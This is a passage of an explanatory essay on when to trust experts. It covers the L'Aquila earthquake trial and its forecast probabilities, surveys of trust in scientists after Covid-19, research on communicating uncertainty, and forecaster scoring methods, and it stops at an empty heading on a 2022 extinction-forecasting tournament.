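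Researchers could also compare dioceses, which Bottan and Perez-Truglia recommend because American dioceses handled the news in different ways. Researchers would need to separate the effect of each accusation from the total loss of churchgoers. A diocese that opened its files would produce more accusations, so it might lose more churchgoers in total than one that kept them shut, even if each accusation did it less harm.

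Such a comparison could also show whether reforms restore trust. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no recovery in participation or giving more than ten years after a scandal. But their data end in 2010, so that finding comes from scandals in 2000 or earlier. Those scandals came before the *Globe* story and the child-protection rules that American bishops adopted in 2002.

An independent inquiry could at least make the absence of accusations informative again. In the example above, an inquiry that uncovered nine in ten cases would cut the chance of a hidden case in a parish with no reported abuse from 4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Parishioners would be reassured only if they believed the investigators had seen all the files, and most would have to trust the inquiry about that.

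## The L'Aquila earthquake and the trial of its risk experts

On 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, a city in the Apennines in central Italy. Six days earlier, the state's earthquake experts had met there to discuss months of tremors. People who felt betrayed by the experts took them to court, and in 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and one official of manslaughter.

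Prosecutors charged the experts with assessing the danger badly and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information", as Nature (2011) reported before the trial. The public prosecutor opened the case by saying that nobody can predict earthquakes, according to *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (Shore, 2012). Many people abroad nevertheless thought that Italy had condemned scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, and thousands of scientists signed petitions in protest. Alexander (2014), a disaster researcher in London, thinks much of the foreign reaction was misguided because it relied on incomplete, second-hand information.

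### A meeting to calm people down

The tremors began in late 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. At least two of his predictions were false alarms. After the disaster, Italy's Department of Civil Protection appointed an international commission, which found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the April earthquake (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*).

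On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national department, phoned the regional councillor Daniela Stati to complain that nobody should make such promises. He then told her that he was sending Italy's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", to "reassure and calm people". He said they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote the call from the court records.

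On 31 March the scientists met local officials for an hour in a session of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on hazards. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the commission's deputy president, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to "reassure the public".

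Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview before the meeting. He said that the tremors were normal, that there was no danger, and that the scientific community considered the continuous discharge of energy favourable. He added that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting.

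### How likely a large earthquake was

Jordan and colleagues distinguish a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. Seismologists cannot reliably predict large earthquakes in the short term, but they can estimate how much a tremor raises the chance of one.

Any earthquake can trigger others, and about one in ten triggers a larger one. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. The April earthquake measured 5.9 on the local scale that gave the 30 March tremor its 4.1 (the better-known figure of 6.3 comes from a different scale). The chance that a 4.1 tremor will trigger an earthquake at least that large is therefore roughly:

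0.10 × 10^−(5.9 − 4.1) ≈ 0.0016

That is about 1 in 600. A full model adds up the effects of all the tremors and allows for how recent they are. Jordan and colleagues report the results of such a model, run afterwards, for the day before the earthquake. It estimated that an earthquake of that size was 5 to 25 times as likely as usual across about 3,600 square kilometres, and about 100 times as likely in the 100 square kilometres where the tremors were concentrated.

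Even there, the chance for that day was far below 1 per cent, because large earthquakes are so rare. If one strikes a particular place every 300 years on average, the chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 110,000, and a hundredfold increase raises it only to about 1 in 1,100.

A different method, based on how often tremors have come before large earthquakes, gives about 0.8 per cent over three days, eight to ten times the model's figure. It would take a long time to find out which is closer to the truth. After 375 similar tremors, the expected number of large earthquakes would be three by this method and fewer than one by the model.

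People who remember tremors that preceded major earthquakes can overestimate the danger of a new tremor. Six of Italy's 26 major earthquakes in the previous sixty years, nearly a quarter, had followed a nearby tremor of magnitude 4.0 to 5.4 within three days. But only 0.8 per cent of such tremors, or 1 in 125, are followed that soon by a major earthquake.

### How a small chance became "no danger"

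The experts concluded on 31 March that there was no reason to call the tremors a "sure precursor" of a strong earthquake. This was correct, but it would have been correct even if the chance of one had been 50 per cent. Residents could not learn from it that the chance had risen or by how much, and the experts gave no figure at the meeting.

The officials wanted to refute Giuliani, who claimed to know that a large earthquake was coming. Scientifically, nobody could know whether one was, but De Bernardinis told viewers there was no danger. His statement comes close to what Jordan and colleagues call an "anti-alarm", a prediction that no earthquake will happen. Such a prediction had no better scientific basis than Giuliani's alarms.

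The theory about energy made matters worse because it implied that every new tremor was good news, whereas in the forecasting models each tremor raises the chance of a large earthquake. By the standard formula, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4 per cent of the energy of the earthquake that followed.

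Such reassurances nearly always look correct afterwards, as do the Zande oracle's permissions to move house. If 1 in 125 strong tremors leads to a disaster, an official who says "no danger" after every one will be right 99.2 per cent of the time.

### Why people stayed indoors

After a strong tremor, families in L'Aquila would leave the house because a stronger one might soon follow. Crispi says fathers passed this rule down to their sons. On the night of 5 April there were tremors at 22:48 and 00:39. Some people who would once have gone outside stayed in, and the earthquake struck at 03:32. The prosecutors argued that these people had relied on De Bernardinis, who had said that the tremors would not get stronger. Neither of that night's tremors was stronger than the one on 30 March, so he seemed to be right. One man told Nature that the officials' assurances had been "anaesthetizing".

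The old rule could not have protected anyone from the three-quarters of large earthquakes that come without a strong tremor just beforehand, and most nights outdoors would have been unnecessary. But a night in the car is a small inconvenience, and whether it was worthwhile depended mainly on the house. The earthquake killed 309 people and drove more than 65,000 from their homes, which is about one death for every 210 people displaced. If the chance of such an earthquake over three days was 0.8 per cent, an average resident had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of dying in it. For someone in a badly built block with a one in five chance of collapsing on her in such an earthquake, the chance would have been 1 in 625.

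A seismologist knew far more than the residents about the chance of an earthquake, so they had good reason to defer to him about it. But whether to sleep indoors also depended on the cracks in their walls and how much they minded a night in the car, which they knew more about than he did. People who let an official's "no danger" replace their family rule, as the pre-emption view implies they should, deferred to him on a question his expertise did not cover. If they had weighed his word as one strong reason among others, they might still have gone outside, because the precaution was so little trouble.

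### What the courts decided

The experts' trial was one of more than 200 legal inquiries after the earthquake, most of them about collapsed buildings. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Imperiale and Vanclay compare the two courts' reasoning, which differed on almost everything:

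| | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | An official meeting whose public role everyone there knew | Not an official meeting, since too few members came and the department had used an emergency procedure |
| What the scientists had to assess | Everything that affected the danger, including weak buildings and where people lived | What the tremors meant, which they assessed correctly |
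| Who was responsible for what the public heard | The scientists as well, who should have corrected misleading statements | Only the department and De Bernardinis |

In November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, upheld the appeal court's decision. It thought the meeting's status did not matter, because the scientists owed the state their best scientific advice either way and had given it. The law required precaution but set no method for assessing a risk. Imperiale and Vanclay object that the scientists were acquitted because of such gaps in Italy's rules. Both higher courts also excused the experts from discussing weak buildings because the experts had known about them for twenty years, which is a poor reason to leave the subject out of advice meant for other people.

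To convict De Bernardinis, the courts had to find that his words had caused deaths. They considered each victim separately, asking whether the interview had reassured that person, whether it was the reason they stayed in, and whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 3:32. The Court of Cassation rejected his lawyers' argument that the victims had made a free choice, which broke the causal link. It allowed judges to start from generalisations about how most people behave, as long as they then checked these against the evidence about each person. The appeal court held De Bernardinis responsible for 13 deaths and acquitted him over 16 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014).

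Later cases show how hard it is to prove that official reassurance led to deaths. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo* reports that in 2016 a court acquitted Bertolaso, whom prosecutors had accused of organising a media operation to reassure people. In a civil case over students who died, judges ruled that the students had stayed indoors through their own "incautious" choice, not because anyone had reassured them. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) adds that the judges found no confirmation that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had set out to calm the population.

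### Who should answer for the advice

Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, INGV, welcomed the acquittals because the scientists had kept to their role of contributing science. On this view, experts are responsible for the truth of their statements and officials for how they use them. *The l'Aquila trial*, by Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues, defends the scientists similarly, arguing that the reassuring message did not come from the experts' meeting and that the 2012 judgment misused scientific results to suggest that the experts could have foreseen a large earthquake. Gresta was defending his own institute, whose former president was among the accused. But De Bernardinis gave the interview before the scientists had met, which supports Gresta's view.

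Judge Billi thought that the scientists also had to answer for the foreseeable use of their words. According to Physics World, he wrote of their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation". The best evidence for this is that late on 31 March, Barberi and Mauro Dolce, who ran the department's seismic risk office, each phoned Bertolaso to tell him that the meeting "went as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that the meeting was a political stunt. The calls are much weaker evidence about the other four scientists, who may not have known what Bertolaso wanted.

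A broad duty of this kind could also make advice worse. If courts punish false reassurance but never false alarms, advisers are safest if they sound the alarm after every tremor. With odds of 1 in 125, nearly all the alarms would be false, and residents would soon stop listening. Officials in some countries already prepare for the worst to limit their own responsibility, while others play down risks to keep people calm, according to the journal article *Opening Editorial*. A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. Experts who learn that an official has misreported the science could be required to correct it publicly, without having to guess how every listener will react.

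Jordan and colleagues would separate advice from decision. They recommend an independent panel of experts to interpret the forecasts, and rules, fixed in advance, for what the authorities do at each level of probability. They suggest setting these levels by comparing costs and benefits. In the simplest version, the authorities act when:

probability of the earthquake > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

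Suppose that evacuating a city costs a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent. The authorities should then evacuate only if the probability is above 2 per cent, and no estimate for L'Aquila came near that. If opening heated shelters for anyone who wants to sleep outside costs only a two-thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 0.05 per cent. The 0.8 per cent estimate and the one eight to ten times lower are both above that, so the authorities could have decided to open shelters and not to evacuate without knowing which method was right.

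The other half of the formula compares lost lives with money and disruption, and seismologists cannot supply it because the comparison is a political judgement. Nobody in L'Aquila made that judgement openly. Stati told the scientists that she and the mayor had to give political answers, then asked them whether to take notice of the people spreading alarm. The department called the meeting, and its deputy head, who had already spoken for the scientists on television, opened it.

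The separation that Jordan and colleagues propose might not have prevented this. Their panel would report to the head of the department. Bertolaso held that post, and he had appointed their commission. The panel would be better protected if it published its advice in its own words before any official summarised it.

### Forecasts since the earthquake

When Jordan and colleagues wrote, Italy had no procedures for making or using short-term forecasts, but the tools were nearly ready. INGV began producing daily aftershock forecasts as a scientific test on 7 April 2009, the day after the earthquake. Statisticians could show that these forecasts were reliable by comparing them with thousands of aftershocks. Forecasts of large earthquakes can't be tested this way, so seismologists have to assume that what works for small earthquakes also works for large ones.

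In 2014, Warner Marzocchi, a member of the commission, and two colleagues described how an Italian forecasting system was set up. In 2015 he, Dolce and others published work on short-term loss forecasts, according to the references in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). A loss forecast must account for an area's population and how well its buildings would withstand shaking, factors that Billi had faulted the experts for leaving out.

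Forecasters elsewhere had been informing the public for years. From 1998 Japan's meteorological agency calculated the chance of large aftershocks over the next three or five days. From 2005 the US Geological Survey published online maps, updated every hour, of the chance of strong shaking in California. For an expected earthquake in the Tokai region, Japan also set up three levels of public announcement, each with detailed instructions for shops, schools and traffic. According to the review *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), forecasting systems now aim to inform the public as well as civil protection agencies, though their designers still face difficult choices.

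Jordan and colleagues wanted Italy to publish its forecasts continuously, even when the chance of a large earthquake was low, so that people would learn what was normal and notice a change. The wording of a forecast matters too. On the night of 5 April, a large earthquake in L'Aquila could be described as "a hundred times as likely as usual", which sounds alarming, or as having a probability "well below 1 per cent", which sounds reassuring. An official could have given both figures and added that anyone in a cracked building might prefer to sleep elsewhere.

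## Trust in scientists before and after Covid-19

The experts at L'Aquila lost the trust of many people who had relied on them. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists as a group were trusted so much that people in very different countries found them credible even when they talked nonsense.

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed this with 10,195 people in 24 countries. They finished collecting data in late 2019, just before the pandemic. They made up two meaningless statements using a program that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One ended, "It is in refining that we are guided." Each participant read one statement from a scientist and one from a spiritual guru. The scientist, supposedly an authority on particle physics, wore a suit and appeared with a chalkboard full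 of equations. The guru wore robes and appeared against a purple galaxy. The statement attributed to each speaker varied between participants.

Participants rated the scientist 0.70 points higher than the guru on average on a seven-point credibility scale, and the scientist scored higher in every country. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports averages of 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru among 301 of the participants, whereas language models given the same statements mostly rated the guru higher. Hoogeveen and colleagues call people's preference for the scientist the "Einstein effect", since most people accept that E = mc² because Einstein said so.

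The participants were not necessarily gullible. Their most typical answer was the midpoint of the scale, a sensible choice for someone who has no idea. But 76 per cent rated the scientist at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 per cent for the guru. People who can't make sense of a sentence can judge it only by who said it, and a physicist presumably talks sense more often than not. Here, though, the physicist was talking about faith, empathy and authentic lives, so participants were giving him credit outside his field.

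Religious people also favoured the scientist, but by less. The scientist's lead over the guru shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, from about 0.9 points at one standard deviation below average to about 0.5 at one above. If the trend stayed linear, the guru would match the scientist only among people more than three standard deviations more religious than average.

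A devout Catholic or Muslim may have no more reason than an atheist to believe a spiritual guru. Hoogeveen and colleagues chose a guru to avoid favouring any one religion, but he was an outsider to most believers. The credibility gap between scientist and guru was smallest in India, China and Japan, where the guru may have seemed less foreign, though Hoogeveen says in the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists carry greater credibility than spiritual gurus* (2022) that the data can't support a firm conclusion about this. The researchers also analysed a survey of 117,191 people. On average, respondents trusted scientists more than traditional healers in 140 of 143 countries. People clearly trust scientists more than spiritual figures in general, but nobody in this study had to choose between a scientist and a religious leader they already followed, such as their own priest or imam.

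### Where trust stands now

Trust in scientists did not collapse after the pandemic. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries most people trust scientists. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and national averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt. In a 31-country poll by Ipsos (2026), 57 per cent called scientists trustworthy, compared with 58 per cent for doctors, 23 per cent for AI chatbots and 13 per cent for politicians.

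Trust in science has fallen since 2020. The Wellcome Global Monitor, one of the largest surveys of attitudes to science, included similar questions before, during and after the pandemic. According to Gale's *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77 per cent in 2018 to 80 per cent in 2020, then fell to 72 per cent in 2025. Strong trust fell by 16 percentage points among people who were struggling financially and by 10 points among those living comfortably.

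The most detailed series comes from the United States, where the Pew Research Center asks people how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports these results. "Republicans" includes people who lean towards the party.

| Survey | All adults: a great deal | All adults: at least a fair amount | Republicans: at least a fair amount |
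|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 35% | 86% | 82% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 87% | 85% |
| November 2020 | 39% | 84% | 77% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 77% | 63% |
| September 2022 | 28% | 77% | 63% |
| October 2023 | 23% | 73% | 61% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 76% | 66% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 77% | 65% |

The share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists stayed between 86 and 91 per cent throughout. Among Republicans, it has fallen 20 points since April 2020. Republicans made up about 46 per cent of the people Pew surveyed in 2025, so this drop accounts for roughly nine points of the ten-point national fall.

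Some of the gap between the parties may have opened because people switched parties, with Republicans who trusted scientists leaving and Democrats who distrusted them becoming Republicans. But switching parties cannot lower trust across the whole country, so the national decline means that many Americans must have changed their minds about scientists.

Between 2020 and 2023, Americans lost confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about, as well as in scientists. Their confidence in these groups has since held steady or risen. In October 2025 it stood at 75 per cent for the military, 70 per cent for both police officers and school principals, 57 per cent for religious leaders, 47 per cent for journalists, 37 per cent for business leaders and 27 per cent for elected officials. In November 2026 only 33 per cent had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest figure for any group in that survey,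 according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). A mistake by virologists can hardly explain why people lost confidence in school principals, so at least part of the fall had a cause that was not specific to science.

Small differences between polls mean little, because answers depend on how the question is worded. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, found 83 per cent confidence in scientists in January 2026, six points more than Pew had three months earlier. But it asked whether scientists act in "your best interest", whereas Pew asked about the public's. The longest American series, the General Social Survey, goes back to 1973. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of its respondents with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 per cent for fifty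 years, while the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. Most of those who lost strong confidence seem to have become lukewarm rather than hostile.

### Which studies can identify a cause

Repeated polls show when trust in scientists fell but not why, because many things happened between surveys. To attribute the fall to the pandemic, researchers need to compare respondents with people who did not live through a pandemic.

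*Revenge of the Experts* (2021), by Barry Eichengreen, Cevat Giray Aksoy and Orkun Saka, combines a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. Psychologists have suggested that people form lasting attitudes between the ages of 18 and 25, so the economists identified who had lived through an epidemic in their own country at that age. They could then compare these people with older and younger compatriots, and with people of the same age elsewhere.

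People who had lived through an epidemic as young adults trusted scientists less, in some cases decades later, and saw less benefit in scientists' work. Their opinion of science as an endeavour was no lower. The effect came from people with little scientific education. Those affected also viewed vaccines more negatively and were less likely to have had their children vaccinated.

This design supports a causal claim better than a trend does. The survey took place before Covid-19, so the politics of that pandemic cannot have influenced the answers. The main threat to the causal claim is that something else may have affected the same young people at the same time. A failing government, for example, might let an epidemic spread and also lead the young to distrust anyone in authority. Even if the effect is real, the study doesn't show whether people were reacting to bad advice, political quarrels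 or the suffering itself.

*Trust in Scientists in Times of Pandemic* (Yann Algan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people in 12 countries repeatedly between March and December 2020. Those who trusted scientists were more likely to support restrictions, follow them and welcome a vaccine. Trust in government had mixed effects, and where the government's advice differed from the scientists', people who trusted the government tended to comply less.

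Algan and colleagues also followed the same people over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed characteristics such as upbringing. When someone's trust in scientists changed, so did their compliance. But someone tired of staying at home may both go out more and lose trust in the scientists who advised staying in, so the influence could run in either direction.

Experiments that randomly assign messages give the strongest causal evidence. But participants read one message and answer immediately, whereas the public heard conflicting messages for two years.

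### Errors, reversals and politics

One well-known reversal in health advice during the pandemic was about masks. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying them. He said masks did not protect ordinary people and that a shortage among health workers would put everybody at risk. On 3 April, the national public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), advised people to cover their faces in public.

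Pew's April survey, conducted after the reversal that month, found confidence in scientists at its highest in the whole series, including among Republicans. If the reversal had destroyed trust at once, the survey would probably have detected it. It may have done its damage later, when critics kept bringing it up, but it cannot have been enough by itself to destroy trust.

The steepest fall came between November 2020 and December 2021, when Republican confidence dropped by 14 points. Officials had to take back several confident statements in that period. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and the agency qualified this within days. In May it told vaccinated people that they could take off their masks in most indoor places, and in July it told those in areas with many infections to put them back on. But in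 the same period a Democrat replaced a Republican as president and his administration announced vaccine mandates, and Pew's figures can't show how much each of these contributed to the fall.

Both parties heard about the same mistakes, though. If mistakes alone had determined trust, Democrats should have lost about as much as Republicans, but their confidence fell by only a few points up to 2023 and then recovered. Republicans may have had more reason to resent the mistakes if they disliked the restrictions more to begin with, but that explanation is partly political.

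Republicans' confidence in scientists evidently depends on more than which party is in power. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Americans' views of how the country's science was doing shifted along party lines. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who thought it was losing ground to other countries rose from 37 to 65 per cent, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell from 44 to 32 per cent. Yet Republicans' confidence in scientists barely changed, from 66 per cent before the change of president to 65 per cent after it.

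Two studies support a causal role for politics. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared areas where viewers favoured different presenters on Fox News, a conservative channel. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus early, while Sean Hannity at first played it down. Areas that favoured Hannity's programme had more cases and deaths in the first weeks. To rule out that careless people simply preferred Hannity, the economists used differences in when people in each area usually watch television, which affect which programme they see. Republicans' behaviour therefore depended partly on which presenter they heard.

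Floyd Zhang's *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023) describes a randomised experiment. Zhang told some participants that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election, then offered them the journal's articles on vaccines. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less, requested far fewer of the articles, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion.

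An endorsement is an unusually blunt way to mix values with facts. More often, officials presented a policy such as closing schools as if it followed directly from the science, although the decision also required weighing infections against lost schooling. Someone who weighs these differently may conclude that the scientists have got the facts wrong or are hiding a political choice behind their expertise. Yet Cologna and colleagues found support for scientists taking part in policymaking in most of the countries they surveyed. *Public opinion divided over role of scientists in policymaking* (APS News, 2024) reported that Americans are split on the question.

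Politics best explains why Americans' trust fell so unevenly, but it explains less well why trust also fell worldwide, and most among the poor. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, told Gale that people in financial trouble may see science as one more institution that is failing them. He also thought the politicisation of vaccines and masks had probably contributed. The survey does not establish a cause, and nobody has yet measured how much each factor contributed to the fall.

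### What admitting uncertainty costs

Officials who overstate their certainty often do so because they fear that people will ignore a hesitant adviser. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw only a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming. Others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true value might be higher or lower.

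Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of that drop. A range may reassure readers because it shows that someone has worked out how wrong the figure could be, whereas "it could be higher or lower" is true of almost any estimate.

Admitting uncertainty helps preserve trust when advice turns out to be wrong. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, in either a confident version or one that mentioned uncertainties. Everyone then received conflicting information about the vaccine. Trust in the government fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation, among those who had read the confident version. Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell further. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) found a similar pattern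 in survey experiments on models of the pandemic. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for using a model in the short term, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science.

Suppose that an adviser loses 1 point of trust immediately by admitting uncertainty, but that if the advice proves wrong, a confident adviser loses 5 points more than a cautious one. Caution then preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of being wrong is above one in five, as it often is early in a pandemic. An adviser who expects that nobody will ever find out whether the advice was wrong, as with a forecast for the next century, doesn't have this incentive to be cautious.

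In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that telling people plainly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not increase willingness. A health minister who cares only about this month's vaccinations might therefore keep quiet about the drawbacks, and so lose trust that a successor will need.

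Saying "we don't know" about a mechanism may lower confidence more than giving a range for a number. Telli Davoodi and Tania Lombrozo asked Americans about a scientific or religious belief they held, then had them imagine that a trusted expert who shared the belief called its mechanism unknown. By Guan's calculation from their data, confidence fell by 1.00 point on a seven-point scale for scientific beliefs and by 0.61 for religious ones. When the expert instead called the mechanism "a mystery", confidence fell by 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and again by 0.61 for religious ones. People seem to expect scientists, more than clergy, to have an explanation. But participants were predicting their own reactions, and they rated their confidence in the belief, not in the expert.

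The public finds open disagreement among experts harder to accept than error ranges or probabilities. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments and found that such disagreement usually had negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none. Under deep uncertainty, experts often disagree about which model to use, so the reassuring results for numerical ranges may not apply when experts cannot agree on how to calculate the range.

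### Competence and motives

People can think scientists are competent and still doubt their honesty. In the 68-country survey, 78 per cent of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most of them were honest, and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. Americans already had concerns about scientists' transparency and integrity before the pandemic, as Yeager noted in *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*, even though Pew found in January 2019 that 86 per cent of them had confidence in scientists.

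Pew's main question is whether scientists act in the public's best interests, which is about their motives. The falling figures are therefore poor evidence that Americans now think scientists know less. The people Eichengreen and colleagues studied had also lost trust in scientists without losing faith in science.

The early advice on masks shows why motives matter so much. Suppose an official is right about masks 90 per cent of the time and always reports what he believes. If he announces that masks don't work, the odds that they don't are multiplied by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Now suppose that when he believes masks do work, he denies it half the time to protect hospital supplies. The same announcement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.7 (0.95 ÷ 0.55). Even if he always knew the truth, the multiplier would be only 2, so greater expertise would hardly help a listener who suspected him of misleading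 the public.

His later advice to wear masks would still count 9 to 1 in favour of masks, because protecting supplies gave him no reason to recommend them insincerely. But a listener who suspected another motive, such as pleasing a new government, would discount that advice too.

More evidence of good results may do little to reassure people who doubt scientists' honesty. They would need to see how scientists treat inconvenient findings and their own mistakes, which most people rarely can. They have more chance to see this kind of behavior in a family doctor. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports that Americans have lost confidence in the country's health institutions since the start of Trump's second term, but not in the people who treat them. A patient who has known her doctor for years may have heard him admit a mistake or advise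 against a treatment he could have charged her for.

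## The forecasting tournament on human extinction

Forecasting researchers try to find out which advisers deserve trust on public questions. They collect probabilities for many events, wait to see what happens, and rely on whoever scored best. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, brought together people with outstanding scores and specialists in dangers such as nuclear war and artificial intelligence. It asked both groups how likely humanity was to die out by 2100.

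### How to score a forecaster

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Lower is better.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. Ana says 50 per cent every time, so she scores 0.25. Ben says 80 per cent for five events, of which four happen, and 20 per cent for the other five, of which one happens. Eight of his forecasts score 0.04 each and two score 0.64 each, so his average is 0.16.

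Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since half of Ana's 50 per cent events happened and four-fifths of Ben's 80 per cent events did. Ben scores better because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call resolution. If he had exaggerated his confidence by saying 100 and 0 per cent instead of 80 and 20, his score would have been worse, at 0.20. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

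The Brier score is much less useful for very unlikely events. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 6 per cent scores 0.0036 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, a difference that would be too small to notice among the errors on other questions. The logarithmic score penalises extreme mistakes more heavily, and a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens, but nobody could apply that penalty after human extinction.

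### Giving better experts more weight

Scores can also determine how much each expert's opinion counts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this in the Netherlands and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts first ask the experts test questions from their own field, usually ten or more, to which only the analysts know the answers. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value.

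A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth about twice in 20 questions. Cooke's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the expected pattern at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with two misses, evenly spread, scores 1, while an expert with six scores about 0.10 and an expert with twelve scores less than one in 700,000.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight. Because calibration scores vary much more than informativeness, an expert cannot make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges.

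Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies by setting the weights with most of the test questions and predicting the answers to the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative, but less well calibrated on the new questions.

Critics dispute how large the advantage is. Robert Clemen (2008) found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Cooke replied that Clemen's way of holding back questions was biased against performance weights. Both sides checked the method against test questions, because the real questions in such studies are seldom answered. Users of the method must therefore assume that an expert who is good at the test questions is also good at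 the real one. This is plausible for a volcano that has erupted before, but human extinction has no past cases on which to base test questions.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts' predictions in the 1980s. The experts did better than random guessing, but they struggled to do better than people from other fields, or than simple rules that extrapolated from how often such events had happened before. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) nevertheless became famous for the idea that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

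In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began funding a contest between teams of forecasters. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and picked out the top 2 per cent, whom it called "superforecasters". The questions covered topics such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold, and most had answers within about a year. The superforecasters mostly kept their lead in later years, so luck could not explain all of it.

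### Who took part in 2022 and what they said

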